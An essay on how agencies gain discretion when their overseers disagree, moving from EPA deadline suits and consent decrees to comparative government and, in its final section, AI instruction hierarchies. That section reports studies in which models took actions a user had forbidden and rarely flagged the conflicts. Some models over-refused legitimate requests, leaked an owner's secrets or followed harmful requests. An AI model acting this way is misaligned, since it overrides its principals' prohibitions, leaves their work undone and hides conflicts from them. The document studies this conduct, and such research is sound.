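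Defenders of deadline suits say the suits carry out the will of Congress, which set the dates and gave citizens the right to sue. A judge who orders the EPA to meet a date is enforcing a statute that the executive has broken. *GAO Debunks Right-wing Fear-mongering Over Environmental Lawsuits*, from the Center for Biological Diversity, which brings such suits, also notes that the EPA asked for public comments on all the settlements GAO studied.

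The scale of the delays supports this defence, but it also gives the agency a choice. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, examined three Clean Air Act programmes in *EPA’s Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence, Climate Change Regulations*. It found that the EPA had issued 196 of 200 rules late since 1993, by an average of 2,072 days, and that 212 of its 322 duties under the programmes were then overdue.

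An agency that is late with 212 duties cannot catch up on all of them at once. If a friendly group sues over a duty the staff care about, a settlement puts that duty first, and less welcome duties wait longer. Congress imposed every duty, but the agency and the plaintiffs have decided the order. This is strict escape if the staff get the order they prefer against the president's wishes, but presidential control if the president's appointees chose which suits to settle. Neither GAO nor the Chamber had evidence about whose preferences prevailed.

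A deadline can also affect what an agency decides. Under a programme to reduce haze in national parks, states write plans for cutting pollution, and the EPA can impose its own if theirs fall short. A paper from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, quotes the EPA as saying that it did not consider New Mexico's plan first because it could not have reviewed the plan and finished its own work by the dates in a consent decree. Yet the agency and the plaintiffs had repeatedly agreed to extend its deadlines, and once adjusted one after the EPA had missed it. The decree did not specify what the plan should contain, but it gave the EPA a reason to prefer its own plan to the state's.

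### How the use of settlements changed with the presidency

In 2013 Scott Pruitt, then Oklahoma's attorney general, and 11 other state attorneys general sued the EPA, claiming that it encouraged environmental groups to sue it. High Country News reported that a federal judge soon dismissed the case. Pruitt later became head of the EPA and in October 2017 issued a directive against "sue and settle". He told staff to publish lawsuits and proposed settlements, consult affected states and companies, and refuse terms that a court could not have ordered.

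Michael Regan, who led the EPA under President Biden, withdrew the directive in March 2022. Even without it, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to publish most proposed settlements under that law and take public comments on them.

Since 2025, the leading examples have involved an administration that wants to remove rules. In January 2025, just before President Trump took office, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished a rule barring medical debts from credit reports. Two trade associations sued. By the end of April, the bureau had joined them in asking for a consent judgment against its own rule, and in July a judge cancelled the rule over intervenors' objections. In a case about credit card fees, another judge granted a similar request the day after receiving it.

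Both judgments avoided the public comment that a repeal normally requires. Just Security notes that one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has applied this requirement to consent decrees that change or rescind rules. The Biden administration used a similar shortcut when it dropped its appeals against rulings that had struck down a Trump rule on immigrants who might need public benefits, then used one of those rulings to repeal the rule immediately. In 2022 Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues questioned whether those steps complied with administrative law, but the Supreme Court did not decide the question.

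The EPA tried to cancel one of its own rules without a settlement. It had tightened its limit on fine soot in 2024 and defended the new limit in court, but in November 2025 it told the judges that the rule was unlawful and asked them to strike it down. They had not ruled when Kranz wrote in June 2026. Another appeals court refused a similar request from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which wanted a ruling on a climate disclosure rule it would no longer defend. The court said the commission had to decide for itself whether to repeal or defend the rule, and in May 2026 the commission proposed a repeal in the ordinary way.

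A decree in a Florida immigration case comes much closer to what McConnell feared. Florida had sued over a Biden policy that let some migrants avoid detention while their cases continued. When Trump took office, he ordered an end to the policy, so the state had what it wanted. The two sides still negotiated a decree, which a judge signed in February 2026. It declares the policy unlawful and bars the Department of Homeland Security from adopting a similar one for 15 years. A president elected in 2028 or 2032 who wanted such a policy would have to ask the court to modify the decree or persuade Florida to agree.

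The Meese memorandum and the 1999 opinion were still in force when the government signed the decree. They did not prevent it because they are instructions to the Justice Department's lawyers, and the attorney general can allow exceptions. Most agencies can't settle a lawsuit without the Justice Department, which makes it harder for their staff to escape control through settlements. The Florida decree mainly extends one president's control into the terms of later presidents. The department's career officials will have less discretion until 2041.

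### The Texas tuition law

Consent decrees can take decisions away from a legislature as well as from a future executive. Detlefsen (1995) argued in *Government Consent Decrees and the Paradox of "Consent"* that an interest group and a sympathetic agency can use one to make policy without involving legislators, and that this policy can go well beyond what a court would ordinarily order. In Texas, the agreement was between the federal and state executives.

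In 2001 Texas passed a law, later known as the Texas Dream Act, that let some students without legal immigration status pay the same tuition as other Texas residents. Students qualified if they had lived in the state for three years before finishing high school there and promised to apply for permanent residency when they could. Residents paid about $50 per credit hour and other students about $458. Some legislators later turned against the law, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that several attempts to change it failed.

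On 4 June 2025 the U.S. Justice Department sued Texas over a state law that let some undocumented students pay in-state college tuition. It relied on a 1996 federal law that bars states from giving such students a college benefit based on residence unless every U.S. citizen can get the same benefit. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, did not defend the Texas law. The two sides jointly asked for a consent judgment, and a federal judge entered it about six hours after the suit began, without asking anyone else to defend the law. A Justice Department official later said the two governments had talked in advance.

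Two advocacy groups, a student and Austin Community College asked to defend the law. The trial judge refused, and on 9 July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal by two votes to one. In *United States v. Texas*, Smith (2026) wrote for the majority that intervention would be futile because the federal law clearly overrides the Texas provisions. The students argued that the state also required a Texas high school diploma, but Smith answered that nobody could qualify without living in the state. Because the groups had never become parties, they could not appeal the judgment itself. In September, the full appeals court declined to rehear the case.

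Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez dissented, partly because federal courts can decide only genuine disputes. The Supreme Court has heard cases in which the government agreed that a law was unconstitutional but kept enforcing it until a court ruled. Ramirez's court had dismissed a case in which Houston agreed with the people suing it and would not enforce the challenged rules. The Texas case fell between these, because Paxton agreed with the federal government but the public universities, which set students' tuition, were still applying the law. Ramirez would have sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether there was a real dispute, and she also thought the 1996 law was unconstitutional.

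The majority did consider the students' main legal arguments, so the Texas law did not fall solely because two executives agreed. If Smith read the federal law correctly, a contested case would have ended the same way. Illinois fought a similar suit, and Dugan (2026), in *Judgment in a Civil Action*, still ruled partly for the federal government. But a state that defends its law can appeal, and the universities in Texas had to charge students higher tuition for a year before an appeals court heard their arguments.

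The judgment shifted influence from the Texas legislature to Paxton and the federal government. The universities did not escape control, since the judgment took a choice away from them and at least one public college wanted to keep the old policy. Legislators can still write a new tuition law, but they can't restore the old provisions while the court's order stands.

Permission to intervene does not guarantee a different result. Kentucky's Council on Postsecondary Education joined the federal government in asking a court to approve a consent judgment invalidating the council's own tuition regulation (*United States v. Kentucky Council on Postsecondary Education*, E.D. Ky. 2026). The judge let affected students intervene in November 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *United States v. Beshear*) but approved the judgment over their objections in March 2026. MALDEF, the civil rights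 group that represents the students, has appealed (MALDEF 2026).

In Kansas, the state's executive branch was divided. On the day the suit began, Attorney General Kris Kobach joined the federal government in asking a court to strike down the state's 2004 tuition law. Governor Laura Kelly and a group of students each asked to intervene. MALDEF reports that the judge refused both requests on 9 September 2026 and entered the judgment Kobach wanted, and that the students have appealed. Kansas voters elect the governor and the attorney general separately, but only the attorney general represented the state in the case.

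## Bureaucratic autonomy under presidential and parliamentary government

The American constitution separates the executive from the legislature. In Britain, Sweden and most other European democracies, parliament can dismiss the government, so the politicians who direct the agencies usually lead the parties that pass the laws. If divided control gives agencies more discretion, agencies in these countries should have less of it than American ones, at least when a single party governs.

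### One chain or several

Kaare Strøm (2000, summarised by Wikisum) describes parliamentary government in its pure form as a single chain of delegation in which each agent has only one principal. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) later compared four links of the chain in 17 West European democracies: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. An official who sets a soot limit in such a system answers to one minister, and legislators who dislike the limit normally have to persuade that minister. Under a presidential constitution, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, so the chain splits at the start and both can put pressure on the agency.

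In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis relies less on the difference between presidential and parliamentary constitutions and more on the number of veto players and how far apart they are. Veto players may include a president, a second chamber or the parties in a coalition. The further apart they are, the wider the gridlock interval and the more freedom Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to have. A coalition of three parties that disagree might therefore protect an agency better than a president and Congress who agree. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* summarises the usual corollary, that countries with more veto players find it easier to commit to a policy and harder to adapt it.

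Tsebelis tested part of this on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart produced fewer significant laws. This supports the claim that veto players who are far apart politically struggle to legislate, but it does not show whether labour inspectors had more discretion under those governments.

### Why American agencies get more rules

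Moe and Caldwell (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, argued that separated powers produce agencies bound by detailed rules, while parliamentary governments leave their agencies more flexible. This seems to conflict with the idea that divided control widens bureaucratic discretion.

Part of their reasoning concerns deck-stacking, in which a winning group writes deadlines and procedures into a statute so that they still bind the agency when the group's opponents hold office. This works because American statutes are hard to repeal. The opponents often have enough votes to demand something in return, and they ask for procedures that slow the agency down. In an earlier essay, which Wikisum also summarises, Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

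A party with a majority in the British House of Commons, by contrast, gains little protection from detailed rules, because the next government can repeal them by an ordinary vote. In the meantime, the rules make the agency harder to direct. The majority also needs no votes from its opponents. It therefore does better to give the agency broad powers and let ministers supervise it.

### Less freedom in law, more in practice

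An agency with little discretion under its statute can still be hard to overrule when it uses that discretion. Suppose an American statute lets an agency choose any policy from 50 to 65 on the earlier scale of regulatory strictness, while a British statute allows anything from 0 to 100. Both agencies want 60. The House still wants 30 and the president 70, so if the American agency's leaders are safe from dismissal, it can set 60 and keep it. The British minister wants 40 and can overrule the agency with a letter, but wouldn't bother over a difference of 5 points or less. The British agency therefore sets 45, which is 15 points from the policy it wants, even though its statute gives it far more discretion.

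If the president could dismiss the American agency's leaders at will, the detailed statute would restrain the president rather than the staff, by ruling out anything above 65.

Detailed American statutes are therefore compatible with the view that gridlock frees agencies. A study of statutes can measure how much discretion politicians grant, but not how much freedom agencies have once they start work.

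### What 4,100 labour laws show

The best-known study of this kind is John Huber and Charles Shipan's book *Deliberate Discretion?*. In the chapter on parliamentary government, *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems* (2002), Huber and Shipan explain that they compared laws within one broad field because no single issue had confronted all 19 of their countries at the same time. According to Kagan, in *Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law*, they examined 4,100 labour laws from 1986 to 1998 and measured detail by length, because longer laws on the same topic usually contain more detailed instructions.

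Laws on sex discrimination illustrate the idea. Employers may need someone of a particular sex for a job, such as modelling clothes. The French law exempts jobs for which sex is the "condition determinante" and adds one sentence leaving the list of jobs to a later decree. The Irish law has two pages on the reasons and circumstances that qualify, and does not explicitly let civil servants refine them.

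Huber and Shipan compared the length of labour laws in 14 European countries, correcting for language and printing style. The laws averaged 5 or 6 pages in Norway, Sweden and Finland, 21 in France, between 38 and 42 in Germany, Italy and Spain, 54 in Ireland and 121 in the United Kingdom. The median country averaged 25 pages.

Other things being equal, majority coalitions wrote longer laws than single-party majorities, and minority coalitions wrote longer ones still. Federal countries also had longer laws. Huber and Shipan argue that parties put the details in the statute when they do not trust one another's ministers. Shaffer reports that American and comparative studies have consistently found less delegation when the executive and the legislature are in conflict.

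Disagreement within the legislature may instead widen discretion. According to Wikisum, Huber and Shipan conclude that conflict between the two chambers of a presidential system leads to more discretion. Kim drew opposing predictions from their book and from Epstein and O'Halloran's. These predictions may therefore apply to different cases, the first to a legislature whose chambers disagree and the second to a united legislature that distrusts the executive.

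Moe and Caldwell's claim is specifically about procedures, where the two systems differ more sharply. Huber and Shipan found that 33 per cent of the language in American state laws on managed care for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, dealt with procedural matters such as deadlines, reports and who could take part in decisions. The figure was 2.3 per cent in 30 employment laws from 12 parliamentary countries. Part of the gap may come from the laws' different subjects, since a law that sets up a health programme probably needs more administrative instructions than one that forbids unfair dismissal.

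Robert Cooter and Tom Ginsburg, whose figures Kagan also reports, found that the U.S. Clean Air Act is almost 9 times as long as its British counterpart and 43 times as long as Japan's. Kagan attributes much of the detail in American pollution law to distrust between a Democratic Congress and President Nixon, a Republican, in the early 1970s. American air and water regulations are even longer than the statutes, so they do not offset the difference in length.

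### Why length can mislead

Britain fits the theory poorly. It has usually had disciplined single-party majorities and a professional civil service, yet its labour laws were the longest in the European sample. Huber and Shipan suggest that the courts are the reason. British judges have traditionally read statutes narrowly, as exceptions to the common law, so drafters write them in detail. Canada, Australia and Ireland, which share that tradition, also have longer labour laws than the continental average, though much shorter than Britain's.

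Page, in *Law and the Construction of Policy*, rejects length as a measure of discretion. Page collected every law that five national legislatures passed in 2014 and set aside budgets, treaties, ceremonial acts and similar items. Multiplying the number of remaining laws by their average length gives the totals in the last column:

| Country | Laws | Average words | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
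| United Kingdom | 23 | 26,002 | 598,000 |
| France | 50 | 13,420 | 671,000 |
| United States | 103 | 6,129 | 631,000 |
| Germany | 48 | 3,858 | 185,000 |
| Sweden | 678 | 625 (estimate) | 424,000 |

The average British law was more than four times as long as the average American one, but Parliament and Congress passed about the same number of words in total. Much of the difference comes from how each country divides its legislation into acts. Length can also be a poor guide to how clear a single provision is. Cooter and Ginsburg's *Leximetrics* (2002) gives the example of a speed limit, which takes one line and is clear to drivers.

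Even a short law may leave officials little discretion. Swedish courts, for example, consult the reports and debates that preceded a statute, so those documents contain some of the detail that a British drafter would put in the statute itself.

Page's more fundamental objection is that European governments mostly delegate to themselves. The ministry that drafts a statute will usually write the regulations under it, so a vague clause lets the same people decide later. A French law of 2014, for example, simply authorised the government to take all the steps necessary to comply with the World Anti-Doping Code. We can learn a good deal from that law about the relationship between the government and parliament, but very little about whether civil servants can defy their minister.

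When Congress delegates, it gives power to an executive it does not control. In a 2014 water law, it told the Army Corps of Engineers to finish feasibility studies within three years. The Corps may take up to three more years if a study is too complex, but it must then write to one committee in each chamber and identify which of the factors listed in the law made the study too complex. Page found such conditions common in American laws and uncommon in European ones, which supports Moe and Caldwell without relying on the length of laws as evidence.

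### Central banks

Central banks show agencies' freedom in practice more clearly, because countries can give their banks similar legal independence but differ in how easily politicians can take it away. In *The Limits of Delegation* (2003), Philip Keefer and David Stasavage compared countries' inflation, central bank independence and number of veto players. In countries with more veto players, independence reduced inflation more, and politicians were less likely to replace the bank's governor. These effects were stronger when the veto players disagreed more.

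Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2 per cent, but the party in power wants 6 per cent before an election and can change the bank's statute alone. If the bank aimed for 2, the party would overrule it. Unions and firms know this and set wages and prices in expectation of 6 per cent, so the bank's independence has no effect. Now suppose the party needs the consent of a coalition partner that wants 3 per cent. The bank can hold inflation at 3, because the partner will refuse any law that raises it further. If the partner wanted 5 per cent, it would still be a veto player, but the bank could hold inflation no lower than 5.

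This is stronger evidence for the gridlock view than the length of statutes, since similar legal powers have different effects depending on who would have to agree to remove them. But politicians deliberately made these banks independent. A bank that keeps inflation low is usually doing what its statute requires, so the result shows that division protects authority that politicians have granted, not that it lets officials pursue their own aims.

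Countries also choose how independent their central banks will be. Hallerberg's *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions* (2002) argues that parties prefer dependent central banks where one party usually governs a unitary state. Governments that grant independence even though they could revoke it may differ in other ways from governments that do not grant it, and those differences may also affect inflation.

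Most countries have made their central banks more independent since the late 1980s. Bodea (2022), in *Central bank independence in Latin America*, examines how politicians there have drawn central banks back into politics and, to varying degrees, reversed the delegation. Most Latin American countries have presidential constitutions, so electing the president and legislature separately does not guarantee a bank's independence. It offers little protection when one party controls both, or when a president can pressure the bank's governor without a new law. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the removal of Federal Reserve governors gives them further protection.

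### Where the single chain breaks down

Coalition partners often monitor one another. If the Greens hold the environment ministry and their Liberal partners fear stricter pollution rules than the two parties agreed on, the Liberals can put one of their own members in the ministry as a junior minister, a practice Michael Thies examined in *Keeping Tabs on Partners* (2001). Liberal members of parliamentary committees can also question and amend the Green minister's bills.

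Under these arrangements, a second party monitors the ministry but does not necessarily direct it. A Liberal junior minister can warn party colleagues about a draft, but the Green minister still instructs the staff. The Liberals, like rival overseers in Washington, have their own reason to monitor the ministry. But the officials have less chance to play one party against the other than an American agency has with a president and a committee chair who can each punish it. If the two parties deadlock in cabinet, the officials may have to continue the old policy.

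A single-party government avoids this problem but may still know too little about what its officials are doing. Huber, in an article summarised by Wikisum, considers how frequent changes of minister can make civil servants harder to control. A minister who stays for eighteen months may leave before learning which of the department's objections are sound. American agency heads arrive with more help because, as Kagan notes, a new president from another party replaces several layers of officials below the cabinet. A British minister brings only a few advisers and depends on permanent staff for almost everything else. Any resulting drift comes from hidden information, which a single principal also faces.

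A government that has the power to abolish an agency will not necessarily use it. Dommett et al. (2016) found agencies in countries with British-style government "surprisingly durable" during a period when governments were trying to reduce their number. Gridlock is unlikely to explain this where one party has a majority. Ministers may have still needed the agencies' work, or preferred to let the agencies take the blame for problems.

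France has both an elected president and a prime minister who needs the support of parliament. When the same side holds both offices, the president usually leads and the chain of command is fairly clear. In 1986, the Socialist president François Mitterrand had to appoint a conservative prime minister, Jacques Chirac. Mitterrand refused to sign a decree on privatising state companies, but Chirac's majority passed the measure as an ordinary law within weeks. A French president cannot veto a law outright, so the split delayed the policy but did not free finance ministry officials to choose their own.

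### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has several principals even though most EU countries have parliamentary governments. It proposes EU laws and carries out many of them. The Council, where national governments meet, and the elected European Parliament must normally both agree to a law, and the Court of Justice can annul the Commission's acts.

The Commission is better protected than an American agency in one respect. The Council and the Parliament usually can't pass a law unless the Commission has proposed it, so even when they agree, they may need the Commission's help to reverse its decision. But each can also act alone. Where a law lets the Commission fill in details through "delegated acts", either body can block an act or revoke the power. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, but this takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and an attempt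 in July 2025 failed with 175 votes for and 360 against.

In October and November 2023, the European Commission put a proposal to renew the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate for ten years to its overseers, the representatives of the national governments. They could not agree. Neither supporters nor opponents reached the required majority, which depends on both the number of countries and their populations. The Commission then adopted the ten-year renewal.

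The Commission got the policy it had proposed because its principals were divided, as the gridlock view predicts. But the same governments had earlier accepted rules requiring the Commission to decide in such a deadlock, and the old approval was about to expire. The Commission's discretion was therefore partly granted in advance. If the committee rules had treated deadlock as a refusal, the same disagreement would have defeated the proposal.

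### What else differs between countries

Comparisons between national governments cannot isolate the effect of divided principals, because countries that divide control differently also differ in their parties, courts and civil service traditions. The United States combines separated powers with comparatively weak party discipline, politically chosen judges and thousands of political appointees. Kagan thinks each of these encourages detailed laws. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to estimate how much each contributes.

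In three welfare offices that Christopher Jewell studied in 2001, the way officials applied the rules depended heavily on the staff, not just on how long the rules were. According to Kagan, officials in Los Angeles followed detailed requirements strictly and often failed to meet the needs of poor applicants. Officials in Bremen, Germany, also had very complex rules, but they had more training and their superiors trusted them to adapt the rules to each case. In Malmö, Sweden, the national law was a two-page statement of goals, and local regulations added 15 pages. Social work training, frequent discussion among colleagues and detailed guidance kept decisions there consistent.

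Comparisons among American states avoid some of these difficulties, since every state has a separately elected governor and operates under the same federal law. In *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes* (2002), Huber and Shipan contrast Texas, which wrote a long, specific law on Medicaid managed care, with Idaho, which passed a short, vague one. Across the states, they found that how detailed these laws were depended partly on whether the government or the legislature was divided, how professional the legislature was, and whether it had some other way to block an agency's rules.

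Another test is to compare agencies in one country before and after its number of veto players changes. New Zealand usually had single-party majority governments until it adopted proportional representation, first used in 1996, and most of its governments since then have needed support from more than one party. If its agencies became harder to direct after the change, a difference in legal tradition could not explain it. But the civil service reforms of the late 1980s could, because they gave department heads much more control over staff and spending.

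## What AI systems do when authorities give them conflicting instructions

Civil servants who receive conflicting orders often have to decide for themselves which overseer to satisfy. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, try to settle the question in advance. They write an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail in a conflict, and train the model to follow it. A model that can send email or change a database may receive instructions from the company that made it, the business that built the application and the person using it. The documents it reads may also contain instructions.

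### Two ways to rank principals

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first. Only OpenAI writes them, nobody can override them, and most forbid the model to contribute to serious harm. OpenAI's other standing instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built the application and then those of the user. If a tutoring company tells the model never to give finished answers and a student asks for one, the model should follow the tutoring company's instruction. Web pages and files have no authority of their own, so a model should ignore an order hidden in a web page unless someone with authority has told it to follow the page.

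The 2025 version also covers conflicts between instructions of equal rank. A later message overrides an earlier one, and if two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. All users share one level, so a director and a trainee typing into the same conversation have equal authority unless the developer ranks them.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions an updated chain of command, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". Under the new version, models should not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. The new version also relies more on their judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to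 handle situations their instructions do not explicitly address. This deliberately gives models discretion, though the Spec warns against privately deciding what a person "really" wants.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists Anthropic first, then "operators" (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users, in a rough order of trust rather than a strict hierarchy. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against their basic interests, and Claude should tell users what it can't help with even if it can't explain why. If an operator's instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should generally follow the more cautious one. An operator can also give different users authority over different matters, such as one over a project's design and another over its budget.

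The two rules for instructions of equal rank can produce opposite results. Suppose a company tells a model never to email clients after five o'clock, and later tells it to answer urgent clients at any hour. An urgent request then arrives at eight in the evening. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule the model sends the email, because the later instruction wins. Under Anthropic's rule it probably waits, because each instructor has something like a veto over risky actions. An American agency's position is closer to that of a model under Anthropic's rule.

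### How models learn a ranking

Eric Wallace and co-authors at OpenAI described the basic training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They generated examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a short poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a lower-ranked instruction contradicted a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, notes that the method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's obedience to the ranking and its resistance to planted instructions. Later researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that respect the ranking.

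However, if the highest-ranked instruction always comes first in the training examples, a model may learn to obey whichever instruction comes first. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, cite earlier findings that models often learn such shortcuts, and that training on instruction hierarchies tends to make models refuse more requests.

### Rank, wording and position

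Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose or in a data format. Given either instruction alone, every model complied at least 94 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then put one instruction in the system message, the opening text in which a business usually places its standing instructions, and the other in the user's message. The share of trials in which a model followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 per cent.

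They also put both instructions in the user's message, to measure the effect of the system message itself. Three models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system message than when it was the first of two instructions from the user, and three others followed it less often. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message least, the difference was 29 percentage points.

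Zeng found that the same Llama model responds much more to social cues than to whether an instruction is in the system message. Some prompts gave the model two conflicting instructions, one attributed to a large majority of professionals and the other to a minority. Zeng measured how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the model's answer. The majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71 per cent of these prompts. When the system message conflicted with a user's instruction, it contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5 per cent of prompts. A user who claims to speak for most professionals might therefore have more influence over this model than the business that deployed it.

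These experiments don't show why one instruction wins, because a system message differs from a user's message in several ways at once. It comes first, has a special technical role, and often reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept each instruction's wording fixed and varied how it reached the model. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with up to five sources of instructions: the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a software tool's output, and a note saved from an earlier session. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Twelve ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 26 configurations in all.

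When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either one followed the first. That share was only 23 to 63 per cent when the same instructions were in separate messages. Replies also tended to follow the first instruction when the operator's policy and the configuration file were both in the system message. OpenAI's rule for instructions of equal rank concerns later messages, so it would not settle a conflict within one message.

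Rank had some effect, but it depended on the model family. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow a hierarchy, followed an operator's policy that came first in 63 and 76 per cent of its conflicts with later instructions. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in between 6 and 42 per cent. When the task was to use a tool or write a file, models in all 26 configurations followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user's message. The system message also contains the list of available tools, so the policy's position relative to that list may explain some of the gap.

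Position therefore gives influence to the engineer whose software assembles the instructions, although neither company's ranking includes that engineer. An engineer who moves a policy from one message to another for convenience may unintentionally change which principal's instructions the model follows, without anyone noticing.

### When there are more than two sources

In one of Laddha and colleagues' tests, five sources each specified a different style for naming a data field. A small Qwen model used the style specified in the tool's output, which has no authority by default under OpenAI's ranking.

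How a model handles conflicts between two sources is a poor guide to how it handles conflicts among three or five, so a principal who tests it against one rival at a time may not learn what it does when several rivals give orders together. Two models can follow each source at the same rates in every two-way conflict and still favour different sources when three conflict. Laddha and colleagues predicted the larger conflicts better, in every configuration, when they accounted for whether each instruction came before or after the task. But even predictions based on how often each source had actually won in the same arrangement were right for only 44 to 70 per cent of replies.

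An obvious remedy is to tell the model how its instructions rank. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions from 1 to 6 and told the models to follow the lower-numbered one when two conflicted. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, the share that obeyed this rule ranged from about half in the weakest model to 98.5 per cent in Qwen3.5-27B with extended reasoning. That figure drops to 87 per cent when replies that followed no instruction count as failures. By this stricter measure, no model respected the order of even two declared tiers in at least 95 per cent of its usable replies.

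ManyIH-Bench, a test by Jingyu Zhang and co-authors (2026), covers conflicts among as many as 12 levels of authority. It has 427 coding tasks and 426 tasks drawn from 46 practical applications, and each instruction has a stated rank. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) reports the main results. The best of ten models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 39.5 per cent, despite scoring above 99 per cent on conventional tests with two levels. Accuracy fell as the number of levels rose. It also fell by about eight points when the researchers expressed the same order of authority with scores instead of ranks.

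Both companies have since released stronger models, and a modest error rate on each conflict can produce a low score on a whole task. A model that settled each of six conflicts correctly 87 per cent of the time would settle all six only about 43 per cent of the time. Even so, the contrast within GPT-5.4's results suggests that the failures of small open-weight models exaggerate the problem for leading commercial models when instructions come from two levels, but not when they come from many.

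### One sentence that removed a safeguard

Pandey studied two sources that had no agreed ranking. One was a "memory" of the user's preferences and past instructions, and the other was a "skill", a developer's document setting out a standard procedure. The study has 52 scenarios, 13 each about facts, format, procedure and permission. In the permission scenarios, the user's memory forbade an action, such as migrating a database, that the skill required.

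Three open-weight models ran each scenario three times under each of three conditions. The first put the skill before the memory, and the second reversed them. The third used the first order and added one sentence giving the skill absolute precedence in any conflict.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 28 per cent of the permission runs without that sentence and in 90 per cent with it. The sentence did not mention safety, permission or irreversible actions, and a developer might well add it to settle trivial disputes about server addresses. Llama-3.3-70B took the forbidden action in 97 per cent of runs under all three conditions.

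The model followed the new precedence rule, so the result is a success for the hierarchy as well as a danger. Before the rule was added, the user's prohibition usually worked as a veto. The rule put the developer in command, and the user lost the veto along with everything else. With only 39 permission runs for each model and condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change is much too large to be due to chance.

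The rule was less effective elsewhere. The two larger models still failed to follow it in up to 17 per cent of runs, depending on the type of conflict. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the skill in 52 per cent of factual conflicts without the rule and 41 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Order also mattered in Pandey's study. In factual and procedural conflicts, every model followed the skill more often when the skill came second, closer to the task, whereas Laddha and colleagues found an advantage for the first line within a message. Position seems to matter, but the two studies used different models and Pandey's instructions were longer, so the results don't give a general rule about where an instruction is most likely to be followed.

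Principals could correct many of these choices if they knew about them. In Pandey's study, 89 per cent of all runs contained no mention of the conflict. When a model used a tool, it almost always produced only the command. GPT-OSS-20B was a partial exception, as 31 of its 155 runs under the first condition stopped with a question to the user about what to do. The precedence rule reduced that to 11 of 156. Laddha and colleagues searched for key phrases and found that at most 3 per cent of replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

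### Loyalty to one principal under pressure

A model may also deal with people who have no authority over it but want something from it. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in such conversations. In one, a model sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000 and wants that minimum kept secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price, then threatens to leave.

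The researchers looked for six kinds of failure. Five harm the owner or a third party: revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, hinting that the owner is eager to sell, putting a concession in writing, and mishandling what other people shared in confidence. The sixth is refusing the owner's legitimate requests, which counts as a failure so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

Nine models failed in less than 20 per cent of trials, and three in more than half, with one in between. The three worst rarely leaked and failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67 per cent of their trials. Li and Shi tried written loyalty rules and additional training, but both involved a trade-off between leaks and excessive refusals. In the terms used for human agencies, a leak is a failure of loyalty, and an excessive refusal is closer to slack because the principal's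 work does not get done.

Each of these conversations had only one principal, so the results do not show how a model would treat two principals who disagreed. A model's own place in a hierarchy can affect its behaviour as well. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which AI systems with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. A government office would also need to know whether a model can serve a director and a trainee at once and keep track of which decisions belong to each.

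### Error or strategy

Most of the failures so far look like errors. An AI model that obeys whichever of two conflicting instructions comes first is not pursuing a policy of its own. In the terms of the gridlock model, it has no ideal point. Its principals may lose control of the result, but that control does not pass to the AI model.

Some evidence suggests more than a failure to notice the conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow. Their predictions were 97 per cent accurate when based on the model's internal activity, and 80 per cent accurate when based only on the type and wording of the conflict. In tests on four of the conflicts, they altered that internal activity and raised obedience to the system message from 13 to 53 per cent. The model therefore represents the outcome internally before it answers. This does not show that it wants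 that outcome, because any system that reliably produces two different results must differ internally between them.

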